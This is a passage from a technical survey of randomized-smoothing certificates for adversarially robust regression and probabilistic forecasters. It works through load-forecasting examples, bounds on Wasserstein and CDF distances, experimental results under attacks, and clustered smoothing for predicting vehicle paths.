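Averaging many noisy forecasts should make the result more reliable, but a single extreme output can pull the average out of the acceptance region, so RS-Reg also assumes that outputs have known limits. If the region is 48 to 52 MW and no output can be more than 20 MW from the centre, the average stays inside as long as at most 10% of the forecasts are outside and the rest average 50 MW. If outputs can be 200 MW from the centre, at most 1% can be outside. The theorem holds only in the limit of infinitely many samples. It also assumes that the accepted forecasts still average close to the unperturbed forecast during an attack, which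 an operator cannot check. For a finite number of samples, Rekavandi and colleagues drop that assumption but widen the acceptance region. For example, their "200% discount" widens a tolerance of 2 MW to 6 MW.

A trimmed mean removes the need for output limits. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) sorts the n noisy outputs, discards a share α from each end, and averages the rest. With α = 0 this is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches one half it becomes the median.

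In the worst case, all the outputs outside the region lie on the same side, and a single one left after trimming can move the average outside the region. The trimmed mean is therefore certain to be inside only if the number of outputs outside the region is at most the number trimmed from one end. The binomial distribution gives the probability of this. The table assumes 50 noisy forecasts, each with a 90% chance of falling inside the region.

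| Share trimmed from each end | Forecasts trimmed from each end | Guaranteed probability that the average is inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 5 | 62% |
| 15% | 8 | 94% |
| 20% | 10 | 99% |

Trimming too little is worse than issuing one noisy forecast, which has a 90% chance of being inside. Rekavandi and colleagues calculate that trimming helps in this case once α reaches about 0.136, slightly more than the 10% share of bad forecasts.

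Enough trimming increases the certified radius. Suppose a user wants the issued forecast to be inside with probability 99%, and p_A is also 99%. A single noisy forecast has a radius of zero. With 50 forecasts and 20% trimming, each forecast needs only a 90% chance of being inside, so the radius is 0.25 × (Φ⁻¹(0.99) − Φ⁻¹(0.9)), or about 0.26.

The method's main test was on a system that works out a camera's position from a photograph. On one outdoor scene, trimming 35% from each end gave almost the same certified error as RS-Reg did with its 200% discount, without widening the region. However, Rekavandi and colleagues estimated p_A from 100 noisy copies at a confidence level of 75%, so up to a quarter of the estimates could be too high.

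### Using the variance and the gradient

Counting how many forecasts fall inside a region does not measure how they vary with the noise. Zhang and Frank instead use the variance of the noisy forecasts and the slope of the smoothed forecast to bound how far the mean can move. Their simplest certificate uses only C, an upper bound on the variance.

Let ρ be the ratio of the likelihoods of a noisy window with and without the attacker's shift. The change in the mean equals the covariance between the noisy forecast and ρ, so it is at most the product of their standard deviations. For a Gaussian shift of size R, the variance of ρ is exp(R²/σ²) − 1, which gives

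worst shift = √C · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1).

Setting this equal to the tolerance ε and solving for R gives the certified radius:

R = σ√log(1 + ε²/C).

The formula does not include output limits because a bound on the variance already restricts how often the model can give extreme forecasts. If σ = 0.5 and C = 0.25, a perturbation of size 0.3 can move the mean by at most 0.33.

Variance alone does not show where the variation comes from. The noisy forecasts may vary because the model follows a steady slope, in which case a small perturbation moves the mean by a predictable amount. They may also vary because the model is erratic. Zhang and Frank separate the two with G, the length of the smoothed forecast's gradient. A slope of G accounts for σ²G² of the variance and moves the mean by at most R·G. Only the rest of the variance needs a worst-case bound:

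worst shift = √(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R·G.

With the same numbers and G = 0.2, the slope accounts for 0.01 of the variance of 0.25. The first term is 0.49 × 0.27 ≈ 0.13 and the second is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the worst shift falls from 0.33 to 0.19. For a tolerance of 0.2, the certified radius rises from 0.19 to about 0.31.

The improvement depends on the slope. If G were 0.9, about 81% of the variance would come from the slope, and the bound would be 0.33 again. For a linear forecaster, all of the variance comes from the slope, so the first term is zero and the bound equals the exact worst case, R·G.

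The operator can estimate G without access to the model's internals. Stein's lemma gives the gradient as the average of the forecast times the noise, divided by σ². Estimating every component of the gradient would take a very large number of samples, but the formula uses only its length. To allow for sampling error, Zhang and Frank use the upper end of the confidence interval for C and, for G, the value in its interval that gives the largest shift.

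A further version also uses the mean and known output limits. The resulting problem has no closed-form solution, but the worst-case model provably varies only in the direction of the gradient. This reduces the problem to one variable, so a computer can solve it.

### Results on images

Zhang and Frank tested their certificates on images, not time series. For the digit-rotation task, which had a tolerance of 10 degrees, they used 100 MNIST images of 784 pixels each. They tried five noise levels and, for each method, kept the level that gave the largest average radius.

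| Method | Best σ | Mean certified radius | Images certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, variance, gradient and output limits | 0.75 | 0.210 | 100 of 100 |
| Mean, variance and output limits | 0.06 | 0.090 | not reported |
| α-smoothing | 0.06 | 0.120 | 94 of 100 |

The certificate with the gradient had a larger radius than α-smoothing on 94 images, and a larger radius than the version without the gradient on 99. The version without the gradient, which uses only the variance, had a smaller average radius than α-smoothing. At σ = 0.5 and above, α-smoothing certified no images, because it requires most of the noisy predictions to fall within 10 degrees of the centre and too few did. The mean of such widely scattered predictions can still change slowly as the input changes.

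The smoothed predictions were also reasonably accurate. With the gradient, 95% of the images had both a correct prediction (within 10 degrees) and a certified radius of at least 0.15, compared with 39% for α-smoothing. At a radius of 0.25 the figure was only 5%.

The results were similar on the age-estimation task. The mean radius was 2.152 with the gradient, 1.651 without it and 0.817 for α-smoothing, which certified nothing on 59 of the 100 images. However, α-smoothing gave the larger radius on 24 images, by 0.234 on average. The age estimator was a pretrained network that Zhang and Frank had not retrained for noise, which suggests the method could also work with a pretrained forecaster.

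Zhang and Frank set a probability of 0.9 for both methods, but for α-smoothing it is the chance that the issued prediction falls inside the acceptance region, while for their own certificates it is the confidence level of the estimates. If the trimmed mean uses thousands of noisy copies, its radius barely depends on P, so the mismatch probably had little effect on the comparison.

None of this shows how large the radii would be on load data. The gradient helps most when a model's response to noise is nearly linear or nearly flat, and forecasters may respond differently from image models.

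### Movement from which forecast?

Zhang and Frank object that earlier certificates measure movement from the wrong point. The theorems in both papers by Rekavandi and colleagues put the acceptance region around the true value, y, which an operator does not know when issuing a forecast. The α-smoothing paper also tells the user to set the region around the base model's forecast, f(x), but the operator issues the smoothed forecast. In the example of the forecaster that jumps between 40 and 60 MW, the base forecast was 60 MW and the smoothed mean was 51.6 MW, so a region of 58 to 62 MW would exclude the issued forecast even without an attack.

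An operator could centre the region on the smoothed forecast instead. According to Zhang and Frank, this invalidates the proof, because the centre then depends on the same random samples that the operator uses to count how many forecasts fall inside. Both papers predate this objection. The operator can avoid the problem by computing the centre from one batch of noisy copies and counting with a fresh batch. Once the first batch is complete, the centre is a fixed number, and the theorem applies to any fixed region.

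Median smoothing does not have this problem, because its percentiles bound how far the smoothed median itself can move. In these experiments, Zhang and Frank compared their method with α-smoothing but not with the percentile bound of Chiang and colleagues, so it is unclear whether their method or the percentile bound would give tighter limits on the same tasks.

Their own certificate has a smaller gap between theory and practice. It bounds how far the exact mean over all possible noise can move, but an operator issues an average over a finite sample. If the variance is 0.25 and the sample contains 10,000 noisy copies, the standard error is 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005. An operator with a tolerance of 0.2 can reserve a small part of it for this error.

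### Sampling cost and confidence

Each noisy copy requires one run of the forecaster. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) reports that the usual practice for classifiers is 100,000 runs per input at a confidence level of 99.9%. If one run takes a millisecond, that is 100 seconds, which is fast enough for an hourly load forecast but too slow for a moving vehicle. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) notes that the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

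For median smoothing, the operator sorts the noisy forecasts and picks one ranked high enough to be above the required percentile with the chosen confidence. Chiang and colleagues calculate its rank from the binomial distribution. In the example with σ = 0.25 and r = 0.1, the bound is the 65.5th percentile. With 10,000 forecasts and 99.9% confidence, the operator must use about the 6,700th smallest forecast instead of the 6,550th. With 100 forecasts, it is about the 80th smallest, which can make the bound much looser.

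The number of samples also limits the radius, even for a forecaster that gives the same answer every time. If all n noisy forecasts fall inside the region, the true share of noisy forecasts that do so could still be below 100%. At 99.9% confidence, the operator can only conclude that this share is at least the n-th root of 0.001. That value is also the highest percentile that the largest of n forecasts can bound at the same confidence.

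| Noisy copies | Highest percentile they can bound | Largest possible radius with σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3rd | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 99.3rd | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 99.93rd | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 99.993rd | 0.95 |

Even the standard 100,000 runs cannot certify a radius of 0.98 at this noise level and confidence.

Many inputs need far fewer runs. Ten copies may be enough to show that no certificate is possible, and the other 99,990 runs are then wasted. If the result is still unclear after 100,000, the operator cannot simply add more and test again, because the first test has already used up the permitted chance of error. Voráček's solution is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a chosen probability, all contain the true share. The operator can check the interval as samples come in and stop once it shows whether a certificate is possible. Voráček tested the method on classifiers,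 but it estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event, so it also works for counting forecasts inside an acceptance region.

The variance and the gradient are harder to estimate rigorously than a share. If one noisy window in a million gives a forecast 1,000 MW too high, it adds 1 MW² to the variance, but a sample of 10,000 copies has a 99% chance of missing it. Unless the outputs are bounded, no finite sample can rule out such a case. Zhang and Frank report that their large-sample approximation is accurate with about 10,000 samples or more, but they used 5,000 in the age experiment. The percentile bound avoids this problem because its binomial calculation is valid for any sample size and any output.

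### Choosing the noise level

All these bounds depend on the ratio r/σ, so an operator can cover larger perturbations by adding more noise, but this also hides more of the information in the window. Hase, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*, measured this trade-off on a dataset of small photographs. Less noise gave higher certified accuracy at small radii but reduced the largest radius that could be certified.

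Too little noise makes the bounds useless for large budgets. For the linear forecaster with σ = 0.25 MW and r = 0.98 MW, the exact worst case is 0.66 MW, but the bound from the variance alone is 368 MW. The bound that also uses the gradient is exact for a linear model, but it would rise to about 37 MW if 1% of the variance came from nonlinear behaviour.

The operator therefore needs noise of roughly the same size as r. With σ = 0.98, the median stays between the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles, which a few hundred runs can estimate. But to cover errors of 0.1 standard deviations in each of 96 readings, the operator has to add noise of almost one standard deviation of the load to every reading, about ten times the error covered. A forecaster that depends on the last few readings would lose much of its accuracy.

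One remedy is to train the base model on noisy windows. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists the drawbacks for classifiers: more computation in training, lower accuracy on clean inputs and no option to certify an existing model as it is. Chiang and colleagues avoid retraining by placing a denoiser in front of the base model. The certificate covers the denoiser and the model together because the shift bound holds for any function of the noisy input. A denoiser brings the noisy outputs closer together, which tightens the percentiles, but it cannot restore details that the noise has erased.

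Another option is to choose the noise level σ separately for each input. Hase and colleagues trained a second network to do this, but an attacker can perturb the input to make that network choose an unsuitable σ. They therefore protect the network with median smoothing, work out every noise level it could choose within a given perturbation budget, and report the smallest radius that any of those levels gives. Without such a check, an operator who adjusted σ for each received window could not rely on the resulting certificate.

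## Certificates for whole forecast distributions

An operator who buys reserve capacity may need the 0.9 quantile of the load at 6 p.m., or the probability that the load will exceed 65 MW. An attacker can change either forecast without moving the median. A certificate for a probabilistic forecast therefore has to limit how far the whole distribution can move, which requires a measure of distance between distributions.

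### Two distances between forecasts

The 1-Wasserstein distance, or W₁, is the average gap between matching quantiles of two distributions. If an attack raises every quantile by 0.2 MW, W₁ is 0.2 MW. Another measure is the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions (CDFs), which is between 0 and 1. A forecast's CDF gives, for each load t, the probability that the outcome is at most t.

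These distances can rank attacks in opposite orders. Suppose a forecast says that the load will certainly be between 49.9 and 50.1 MW.

| Attack | W₁ | Largest CDF gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raises every quantile by 0.2 MW | 0.2 MW | 1 |
| Raises the top 1% of quantiles by 100 MW | 1 MW | 0.01 |

The small shift produces the largest possible CDF gap because the original forecast gives a 100% probability of a load below 50.1 MW and the attacked forecast gives 0%. The rare extreme forecasts barely affect the CDF gap, but they move the mean by 1 MW.

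A limit on W₁ is useful when costs rise steadily with the load. If each extra megawatt adds at most L to the cost, the expected cost changes by at most L × W₁. However, individual quantiles can shift by much more than W₁. If W₁ is 0.5 MW, the top 1% of quantiles could each rise by 50 MW.

If a certificate limits the gap between the original and perturbed forecast CDFs to κ, the probability of crossing any threshold changes by at most κ. The perturbed 0.9 quantile also stays between the original quantiles at levels 0.9 − κ and 0.9 + κ. If κ is above 0.1, the certificate places no upper limit on the 0.9 quantile.

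### Robustness as a limit on W₁

Yoon and colleagues call a forecaster robust at a given window if every perturbation smaller than the budget moves the forecast distribution for each future step by less than ε in W₁, the Wasserstein-1 distance. They chose W₁ partly because forecasters often report quantiles, and partly because it bounds the change in any Lipschitz statistic that an attacker might target.

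The definition treats each future hour separately, so it can miss changes in how the hours relate to each other. Suppose a forecast gives two hours the same load, either 40 or 60 MW with equal probability. An attack changes the forecast so that one hour is at 40 MW whenever the other is at 60 MW. Each hour's distribution is unchanged, so W₁ is zero. But the sum of the two loads was either 80 or 120 MW before the attack, and afterwards it is always 100 MW. An operator sizing a battery for both hours would choose the wrong size.

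### A bound on the rate of change

Yoon and colleagues make a forecaster robust in this sense with randomized smoothing, drawing one possible future from the forecaster for each noisy window. The draws together form the smoothed distribution, a mixture of the forecasts for all the noisy windows. Let G(t) be its CDF.

Each value of G(t) is a probability, so the Gaussian shift bound from the previous section applies to it. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the general principle that smoothing certifies the average of any bounded function. For a very small perturbation of size r, a probability p can change by at most about φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) · r/σ, where φ is the standard Gaussian density. For example, a probability of 50% can change by up to about 0.40 r/σ, and one of 99% by only about 0.027 r/σ.

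W₁ is also the area between the two CDFs. Adding up the possible changes over all loads t gives Theorem 1 of Yoon and colleagues:

rate of change of W₁ ≤ (1/σ) ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(G(t))) dt.

If the smoothed distribution is Gaussian with standard deviation s, the integral equals s and the bound is s/σ. For the linear forecaster with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which has no uncertainty of its own, s is 0.678σ, so the bound is 0.678 MW per MW of perturbation, which is exact.

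The bound is much looser for a probabilistic forecaster. Suppose the same linear model outputs a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 2 MW, and the smoothing noise is 0.25 MW. The smoothed distribution has a standard deviation of about 2.01 MW, so the bound is 8.0 MW per megawatt of perturbation. The true rate is still 0.678, because a perturbation moves the whole distribution without changing its shape. The bound is loose because the theorem uses only the total spread of the draws, which combines the model's forecast uncertainty with its sensitivity to noise.

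### From a rate to a budget

Theorem 1 holds only in the limit as the perturbation shrinks to zero. The rate at the received window does not bound how far the forecast distribution can move under a perturbation budget of 0.1 MW, because the rate may be higher at nearby windows.

Corollary 4 of Yoon and colleagues covers larger perturbations. If extreme outputs are rare enough at every window, W₁ is at most a constant C times the size of the perturbation. This condition holds for common output distributions, including the Gaussian, if the mean and variance stay within fixed limits. The appendix gives a formula for C, but Yoon and colleagues never evaluate it for a dataset or model. Their result tables report only forecast error and inconsistency, with no numerical certificate.

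In the linear example, suppose the operator clips every draw to between 20 and 70 MW, the noise is 0.25 MW and the budget is 0.1 MW. The table compares the bound the formula gives with alternatives that follow from the same theory. All the figures are new calculations, not results from the paper.

| Method | Bound on W₁ |
|---|---|
| Constant from the appendix | 45 MW |
| Highest rate that Theorem 1 allows for outputs between 20 and 70 MW | 8.0 MW |
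| Percentile bound, applied to every quantile and averaged | 0.80 MW |
| True worst case, ignoring clipping | 0.068 MW |

The appendix constant is almost useless here because no forecast can move by more than 50 MW. It also grows with the square root of the window length and would give 274 MW for a window of 96 readings. The percentile bound is far tighter because it uses the actual spread of the smoothed forecast, and it holds for any budget.

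The operator can also use the shift bound to answer the original question. If the smoothed forecast gives a 5% probability that the load will exceed 65 MW, and r/σ = 0.4, it would have given a probability between 2.0% and 10.7% without the attack.

### When a corrupted reading arrives

Yoon and colleagues also consider consistency over time. Suppose an operator issues a 24-hour forecast at noon, and a corrupted reading arrives at 1 p.m. The updated forecast for the evening should stay close to the earlier one. Their definition drops the first hour of the old forecast and compares the hours that both forecasts cover.

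The size of the perturbation is the gap between the new reading and the model's forecast for that hour. A correct but surprising reading therefore counts as a large perturbation, even though a good forecaster should respond to it.

Future smoothing adds noise to the new reading and to the earlier forecasts that the model feeds back as inputs, but not to the original window. At each step, the algorithm feeds back the mean of the draws. Corollary 5 bounds the change in the forecast by a constant times the size of the perturbation, but again gives no value for the constant.

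The proof suggests that this constant can become very large, because an error in one hour feeds into the next. If every step has a constant of 1, the bound doubles each hour and the multiplier reaches about 8.4 million by the 24th hour. With a constant of 0.1 per step, the multiplier at that hour is only 0.9.

The experiments used DeepAR, an autoregressive recurrent network. Yoon and colleagues measured the disagreement between the old and new forecasts relative to the size of the old one. On M4-Daily, a collection of daily series from a forecasting competition, doubling a reading caused a disagreement of 0.269. Future smoothing reduced this to 0.185, while training the network on noisy data without smoothing reduced it to 0.097.

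Smoothing made the forecasts less consistent when the new reading was correct, raising the disagreement from 0.007 to 0.037 on M4-Daily and from 0.017 to 0.044 on electricity data.

### A bound on the CDF gap

Liu and colleagues extended smoothing to forecasters that read several series at once, and used the largest CDF gap instead of W₁. For d series, the CDF gives the probability that every series stays at or below its own threshold. Their Theorem 4.1 states that

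largest CDF gap ≤ (√d/σ) · ‖δ‖₂.

Unlike Theorem 1 of Yoon and colleagues, this theorem holds for perturbations of any size. But a CDF gap cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information once its right-hand side reaches 1. With ten series and σ = 0.1, that happens at a perturbation of about 0.032.

The Gaussian shift bound gives a much tighter limit. A probability changes most when its values before and after the attack are equally far from one half, which gives a maximum change of

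2Φ(r/2σ) − 1.

This is the total variation distance between the noisy windows with and without the attack, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) also uses the fact that the distance between two inputs limits the total variation between the Gaussians centered on them. The table compares the two formulas for d = 10 and σ = 0.1, a new calculation that does not appear in the paper by Liu and colleagues.

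| Size of perturbation | Bound from Theorem 4.1 | Total-variation bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 0.032 | 1 (no information) | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | no information | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | no information | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | no information | 0.99 |

The number of series does not appear in the total-variation bound, because only the noise in the direction of the perturbation matters. The proof of Theorem 4.1 contains an intermediate quantity, about 0.80 ‖δ‖₂/σ, that also does not involve the number of series. The last step of the proof replaces it with a larger quantity that depends on the length of the whole noise vector.

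That step also wrongly gives the noise a typical length of √d. The noise has one entry for each series at each time step, so with T time steps its typical length is √(dT). The theorem is still true, because the quantity before the last step is already below the stated limit.

The total-variation bound also covers events that involve several hours, such as the load staying above 65 MW from 5 p.m. to 8 p.m., so it detects the change that W₁ missed in the two-hour example above.

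### Mixtures and averages

These theorems apply to the mixture of forecasts from the noisy windows. Yoon and colleagues' input-smoothing algorithm samples this mixture correctly because it adds fresh noise to the window for each draw and keeps all the draws.

The smoothing algorithm that Liu and colleagues print outputs the average of draws from n noisy windows, not a draw from the mixture. Suppose the forecaster gives 40 or 60 MW with equal probability. A draw from the mixture is still either 40 or 60 MW, but the average of 100 draws is about 50 MW, with a standard deviation of 1 MW. An operator who read quantiles from such averages would greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

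The shift bound can cover the distribution of this average, which Theorem 4.1 does not, but the result is weaker because the attacker's perturbation affects all n noisy windows. With σ = 0.1 and a perturbation of 0.01, the limit on the change in any probability rises from 0.04 for one draw to 0.38 for an average of 100 draws.

Liu and colleagues evaluate their forecasts by quantiles, which requires draws that vary, so the experiments may not have followed the printed algorithm exactly. Future smoothing also uses an average when it feeds forecasts back, but its theory defines the smoothed forecaster the same way.

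### Noise that depends on the readings

The experiments in both papers also depart from the theory by making the noise proportional to each reading. With σ = 0.1, a reading of 50 MW gets noise with a standard deviation of 5 MW, and a reading of 45 MW gets noise with a standard deviation of 4.5 MW. The theorems assume that the noise has the same standard deviation σ at the true window and the attacked one. Cullen and colleagues likewise describe smoothing certificates as guarantees against additive perturbations, with noise of a fixed σ.

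Yoon and colleagues' procedure sets the noise scale from the window it receives, so an attacker who changes a reading also changes the noise. They argue that their theory still applies if the forecaster is rescaled for each input. This works if the scale stays fixed during the attack, but in their procedure the attack can change it.

The mismatch in noise levels has a larger effect over many readings. If an attacker lowers all 96 readings in a window by 10%, the difference in noise levels alone could change the probability of some event by up to 0.53. Adding more noise does not reduce this effect, because the noise level at the attacked window is always 90% of the level at the true one.

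Readings of zero, such as solar output at night, are worse still. They receive no noise, so changing one to 0.01 MW can completely change the smoothed forecast.

Relative distances also depend on which value they are measured from. If an attacker lowers a reading from 50 to 45 MW, the change is 10% of the true value. A defender who allows for a 10% error around the received value covers 40.5 to 49.5 MW, which excludes the true reading. An ordinary certificate at the received window covers the true window because the distance between them is the same in both directions, but this argument doesn't hold for relative distances.

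The operator can avoid these problems by fixing the noise level for each meter in advance, using data that the attacker cannot alter. If readings are always positive, the operator can instead take their logarithms and add noise of a fixed size. Yoon and colleagues note that their theorems also apply to invertible transformations of the input, and give the frequency domain as an example. With logarithms, the certificate covers proportional changes, and the distance from 50 to 45 MW is the same as from 45 to 50.

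### How the defences performed under attack

Yoon and colleagues tested smoothing and noisy training against Dang-Nhu and colleagues' gradient attack on four datasets. They trained with noise of 0.1 and smoothed with noise of 0.5, except on Electricity, where they smoothed with 0.1. The table shows the error at the last forecast step as a share of the true values, averaged over ten runs. The attacker has a relative ℓ2 budget of 1.0, enough to change each of 96 readings by about 10%.

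| Dataset | No defence | Smoothing | Noisy training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange Rate | 0.210 | 0.192 | 0.117 | 0.099 |
| M4-Daily | 0.376 | 0.327 | 0.219 | 0.194 |
| Traffic | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.378 | 0.348 |
| Electricity | 0.403 | 0.401 | 0.306 | 0.307 |

Noisy training helped more than smoothing on every dataset, although only smoothing comes with a theorem. Noisy training also reduced the error on clean data, for example from 0.075 to 0.067 on Electricity over the whole horizon. However, it did not help at every attack size. With an attack budget of 1.4 on M4-Daily, the error was 0.493 with noisy training and 0.442 with no defence.

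On Traffic, smoothing raised the clean error at the last step from 0.183 to 0.229. On Electricity, smoothing with less noise made almost no difference, with or without an attack.

These tests measure the error of a point forecast, while the theorems bound how far a distribution can move. The budgets are also large relative to the noise. Even if the noise had a fixed scale, the total-variation bound at a budget of 1.0 would be 0.68 with σ = 0.5 and almost 1 with σ = 0.1.

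Liu and colleagues compared smoothing with mini-max training, in which a second network learns to produce harmful perturbations while the forecaster learns to predict well despite them. Mini-max training provides no certificate. Their smoothed model was also trained on noisy data, so the difference between the "noisy training" and "smoothing" columns below is the effect of smoothing itself. The table gives DeepVAR's average quantile loss under the partly random version of their attack, with nine series altered.

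| Dataset | No defence | Noisy training | Smoothing | Mini-max training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.03 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Traffic | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Taxi | 2.48 | 2.12 | 2.24 | 1.49 |
| Wiki | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

Smoothing raised the loss of the noisily trained model on Electricity from 0.81 to 0.89. But the results vary widely, with a reported spread of 0.37 for the undefended model and 0.28 for noisy training. Smoothing clearly helped only on Wiki, a dataset of daily page views for Wikipedia articles.

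The certificate cannot explain these results either way. The attacker could change each reading by up to half the largest value in the window. A full-sized change to a single reading is at least five times the noise level of 0.1, which already brings the total-variation bound to 0.99.

The ranking of defences also depends on the model and the measure of error. For Informer, a transformer that gives point forecasts, mini-max training did worst on Traffic under the gradient attack. With nine series altered and a 24-hour horizon, its mean squared error was 2.18, compared with 1.31 without a defence and 0.81 with smoothing. On Electricity under the same type of attack, mini-max training gave DeepVAR the lowest quantile loss but the highest percentage error.

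### Later forecasters

These experiments date from 2022 and 2023, and pretrained models have since changed the field. *Reverso* (2026), for example, compares six pretrained forecasters by the accuracy of their distributions. Its robustness test varies the random seed used in training, not the input. Zhang and colleagues attacked pretrained forecasters and measured the damage, but did not prove a limit on it.

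Four searches, all limited to the preprint server arXiv, found no later certificate for a forecast distribution. Two were about certified probabilistic forecasting, one about attacks on pretrained forecasters, and one about Wasserstein certificates for models with random outputs. None was specific to transformers.

The closest results address other problems. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) and *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (2024) certify class labels. *GeoCert* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecaster with built-in certification, but its certificates mainly concern whether a forecast satisfies constraints such as physical laws. A forecast could satisfy all of these constraints and still change greatly under attack.

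Smoothing would also work with a pretrained model. If the model outputs quantiles directly, as Chronos-2 does, the operator can avoid the loose bounds on mixtures by treating each predicted quantile as a separate point forecast, taking its median over the noisy windows, and applying the percentile bound to that median.

In the linear example with a standard deviation of 2 MW, this limits every quantile's movement to 0.068 MW, compared with 0.80 MW for the mixture. Each model run provides all the quantiles, so little extra computation is needed, but the operator must choose a confidence level that holds for all of them together.

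## Certificates when several futures are likely: predicting the paths of vehicles and people

A car waits at a junction to turn left across oncoming traffic. In the next two seconds it will either stay where it is or drive 10 m into the turn. Suppose a forecaster runs on many noisy copies of the car's past path, and 60% of the forecasts predict that it will wait and 40% that it will turn. The mean forecast puts the car 4 m into the turn, in the oncoming lane, where no driver would stop.

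This mean is nevertheless quite stable. If the attacker's budget r is 0.4 times the noise level σ, the Gaussian shift bound keeps the share of turns between 26% and 56%, so the mean stays between 2.6 and 5.6 m. A certificate with a tolerance of 2 m holds, even though the forecast is wrong by at least 4 m whether or not the car turns.

The median avoids the middle of the road here, but when it is taken separately for each of two coordinates, it can also give a position that is in none of the forecasts. Suppose a car is equally likely to end up 10 m ahead and 10 m to the left, 10 m ahead and 10 m to the right, or 20 m straight ahead. The medians of the two coordinates give a position 10 m straight ahead.

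A trimmed mean has a similar problem. With 30 noisy copies and 40% trimmed from each end, six forecasts remain. In the example of the waiting car, these six include both waiting and turning in about 40% of runs, and the issued forecast is then between 1.7 and 8.3 m.

### Smoothing each cluster separately

Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, avoid such blends by averaging only forecasts that resemble each other. Their method has five steps:

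1. Run the forecaster on many noisy copies of the input and group the outputs into clusters.
2. Draw a box around most of each cluster, for example 85% of its forecasts.
3. Divide the whole output space into parts by assigning every possible forecast to the nearest box.
4. Draw N new noisy forecasts and sort them into the parts. Within each part, trim a share α from each end of every coordinate and average the rest.
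5. Issue one of these averages at random, with a probability equal to its part's share of the N forecasts.

For the car at the junction, the smoothed forecaster predicts "wait" about 60% of the time and "turn" about 40%, and it never predicts a position in between.

Theorem 3.1 gives a lower bound on the probability that the issued forecast falls inside one of the boxes, for every perturbation up to r. For a single part, let p be the probability under attack that a noisy forecast falls in the part, and q a lower bound on the probability that it falls in the part's box. The part then contributes at least

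Σₛ (s/N) · P(s of the N forecasts fall in the part) · P(at least s − ⌊αs⌋ of those s fall in the box),

where s runs from 1 to N. The factor s/N is the chance of issuing this part's average. The last factor is the chance that trimming removes every forecast outside the box, and it depends on q/p, the share of the part's forecasts that are in the box. Because the method trims each coordinate separately, the proof only works for boxes whose sides are parallel to the axes.

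The operator doesn't know p, since it depends on the attack. The shift bound gives a range for it in each part, and the values for all parts must add up to 1. The certificate is the smallest total any permitted combination can produce. This minimum is hard to compute exactly, so Figueiredo and colleagues use a linear program to compute a slightly lower value. They estimate the starting probabilities from a fresh batch of noisy forecasts, with a confidence level that covers all the parts together.

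### How tight the bound is

The theorem helps in the junction example. Suppose each box contains 90% of its cluster, α is 0.4 and the number of noisy copies is very large. An average is then almost certain to be in its box if more than 60% of the part's forecasts are in that box. With r/σ = 0.1, at least 74% of the turning forecasts and 78% of the waiting ones remain in their boxes, so the guaranteed probability is close to 100%. For a single noisy forecast, without averaging, the guaranteed probability is only 88%.

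With r/σ = 0.4, the order reverses. The theorem allows for an attack that raises the share of waiting forecasts from 60% to 74% and lowers the share in the waiting box from 54% to 38%. Only about half of the waiting forecasts would then be in their box. That is too few for the waiting part to count, which leaves only the turning part, and its share may be as low as 26%.

No attack within the budget can do this, because it would require 36% of all noisy forecasts to fall in the waiting part but outside its box. That share is 6% before the attack, and the shift bound limits it to 12%. Applying the shift bound directly to these forecasts gives a much better certificate.

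| r/σ | Single noisy forecast | Theorem 3.1 | Shift bound applied to stray forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 0.4 | 81% | 26% | about 100% |

These new calculations assume a very large number of noisy copies. With 30 copies, the number used in one of the experiments, the figures for the two clustered bounds would be lower. Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can become more conservative as the number of clusters grows, and they suggest future research on tightening it.

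### When an attack moves probability between clusters

The certificate covers the two boxes together, so it can still hold when an attack raises the probability of a turn from 40% to 56%, as long as almost every issued forecast stays in one of the boxes. For a driver deciding whether to go, that change could matter more than a small shift in either path.

The operator can bound the change separately, because the theorem already uses a range for each part's probability. Suppose an automated car drives on only if the other car will wait with a probability of at least 95%. With r/σ = 0.4, a received forecast of 96% could correspond to an untampered forecast of 91%. The automated car must therefore require a received forecast of 98% to be sure that the untampered one was at least 95%.

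The proof also assumes that the parts stay the same during an attack, but the algorithm builds them around the window it receives. The certificate therefore describes what the true window would have produced with these parts. If the operator had received the true window, the algorithm would have drawn somewhat different boxes, and the theorem does not cover that difference.

### Experiments with clustered smoothing

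Figueiredo and colleagues tested the method on L-GAP, a driving-simulator dataset in which people decide whether to turn left in front of an oncoming car. The forecaster, TrajFlow, predicted 20 positions over two seconds. The researchers used their knowledge of the situation to define two clusters, one for waiting and one for turning.

In a test on 200 situations, an automated car went ahead if the forecast gave more than a 95% probability that the other driver would wait. The decision counted as risky if the other driver then turned, which happened in 2.5% of cases with clustered smoothing, 7.5% with the plain mean and 16.5% with the trimmed mean. Figueiredo and colleagues explain that averaging makes the forecaster overconfident in one behaviour. However, a car that never goes ahead would have a risk rate of zero, so the rate alone doesn't measure how useful the forecasts are.

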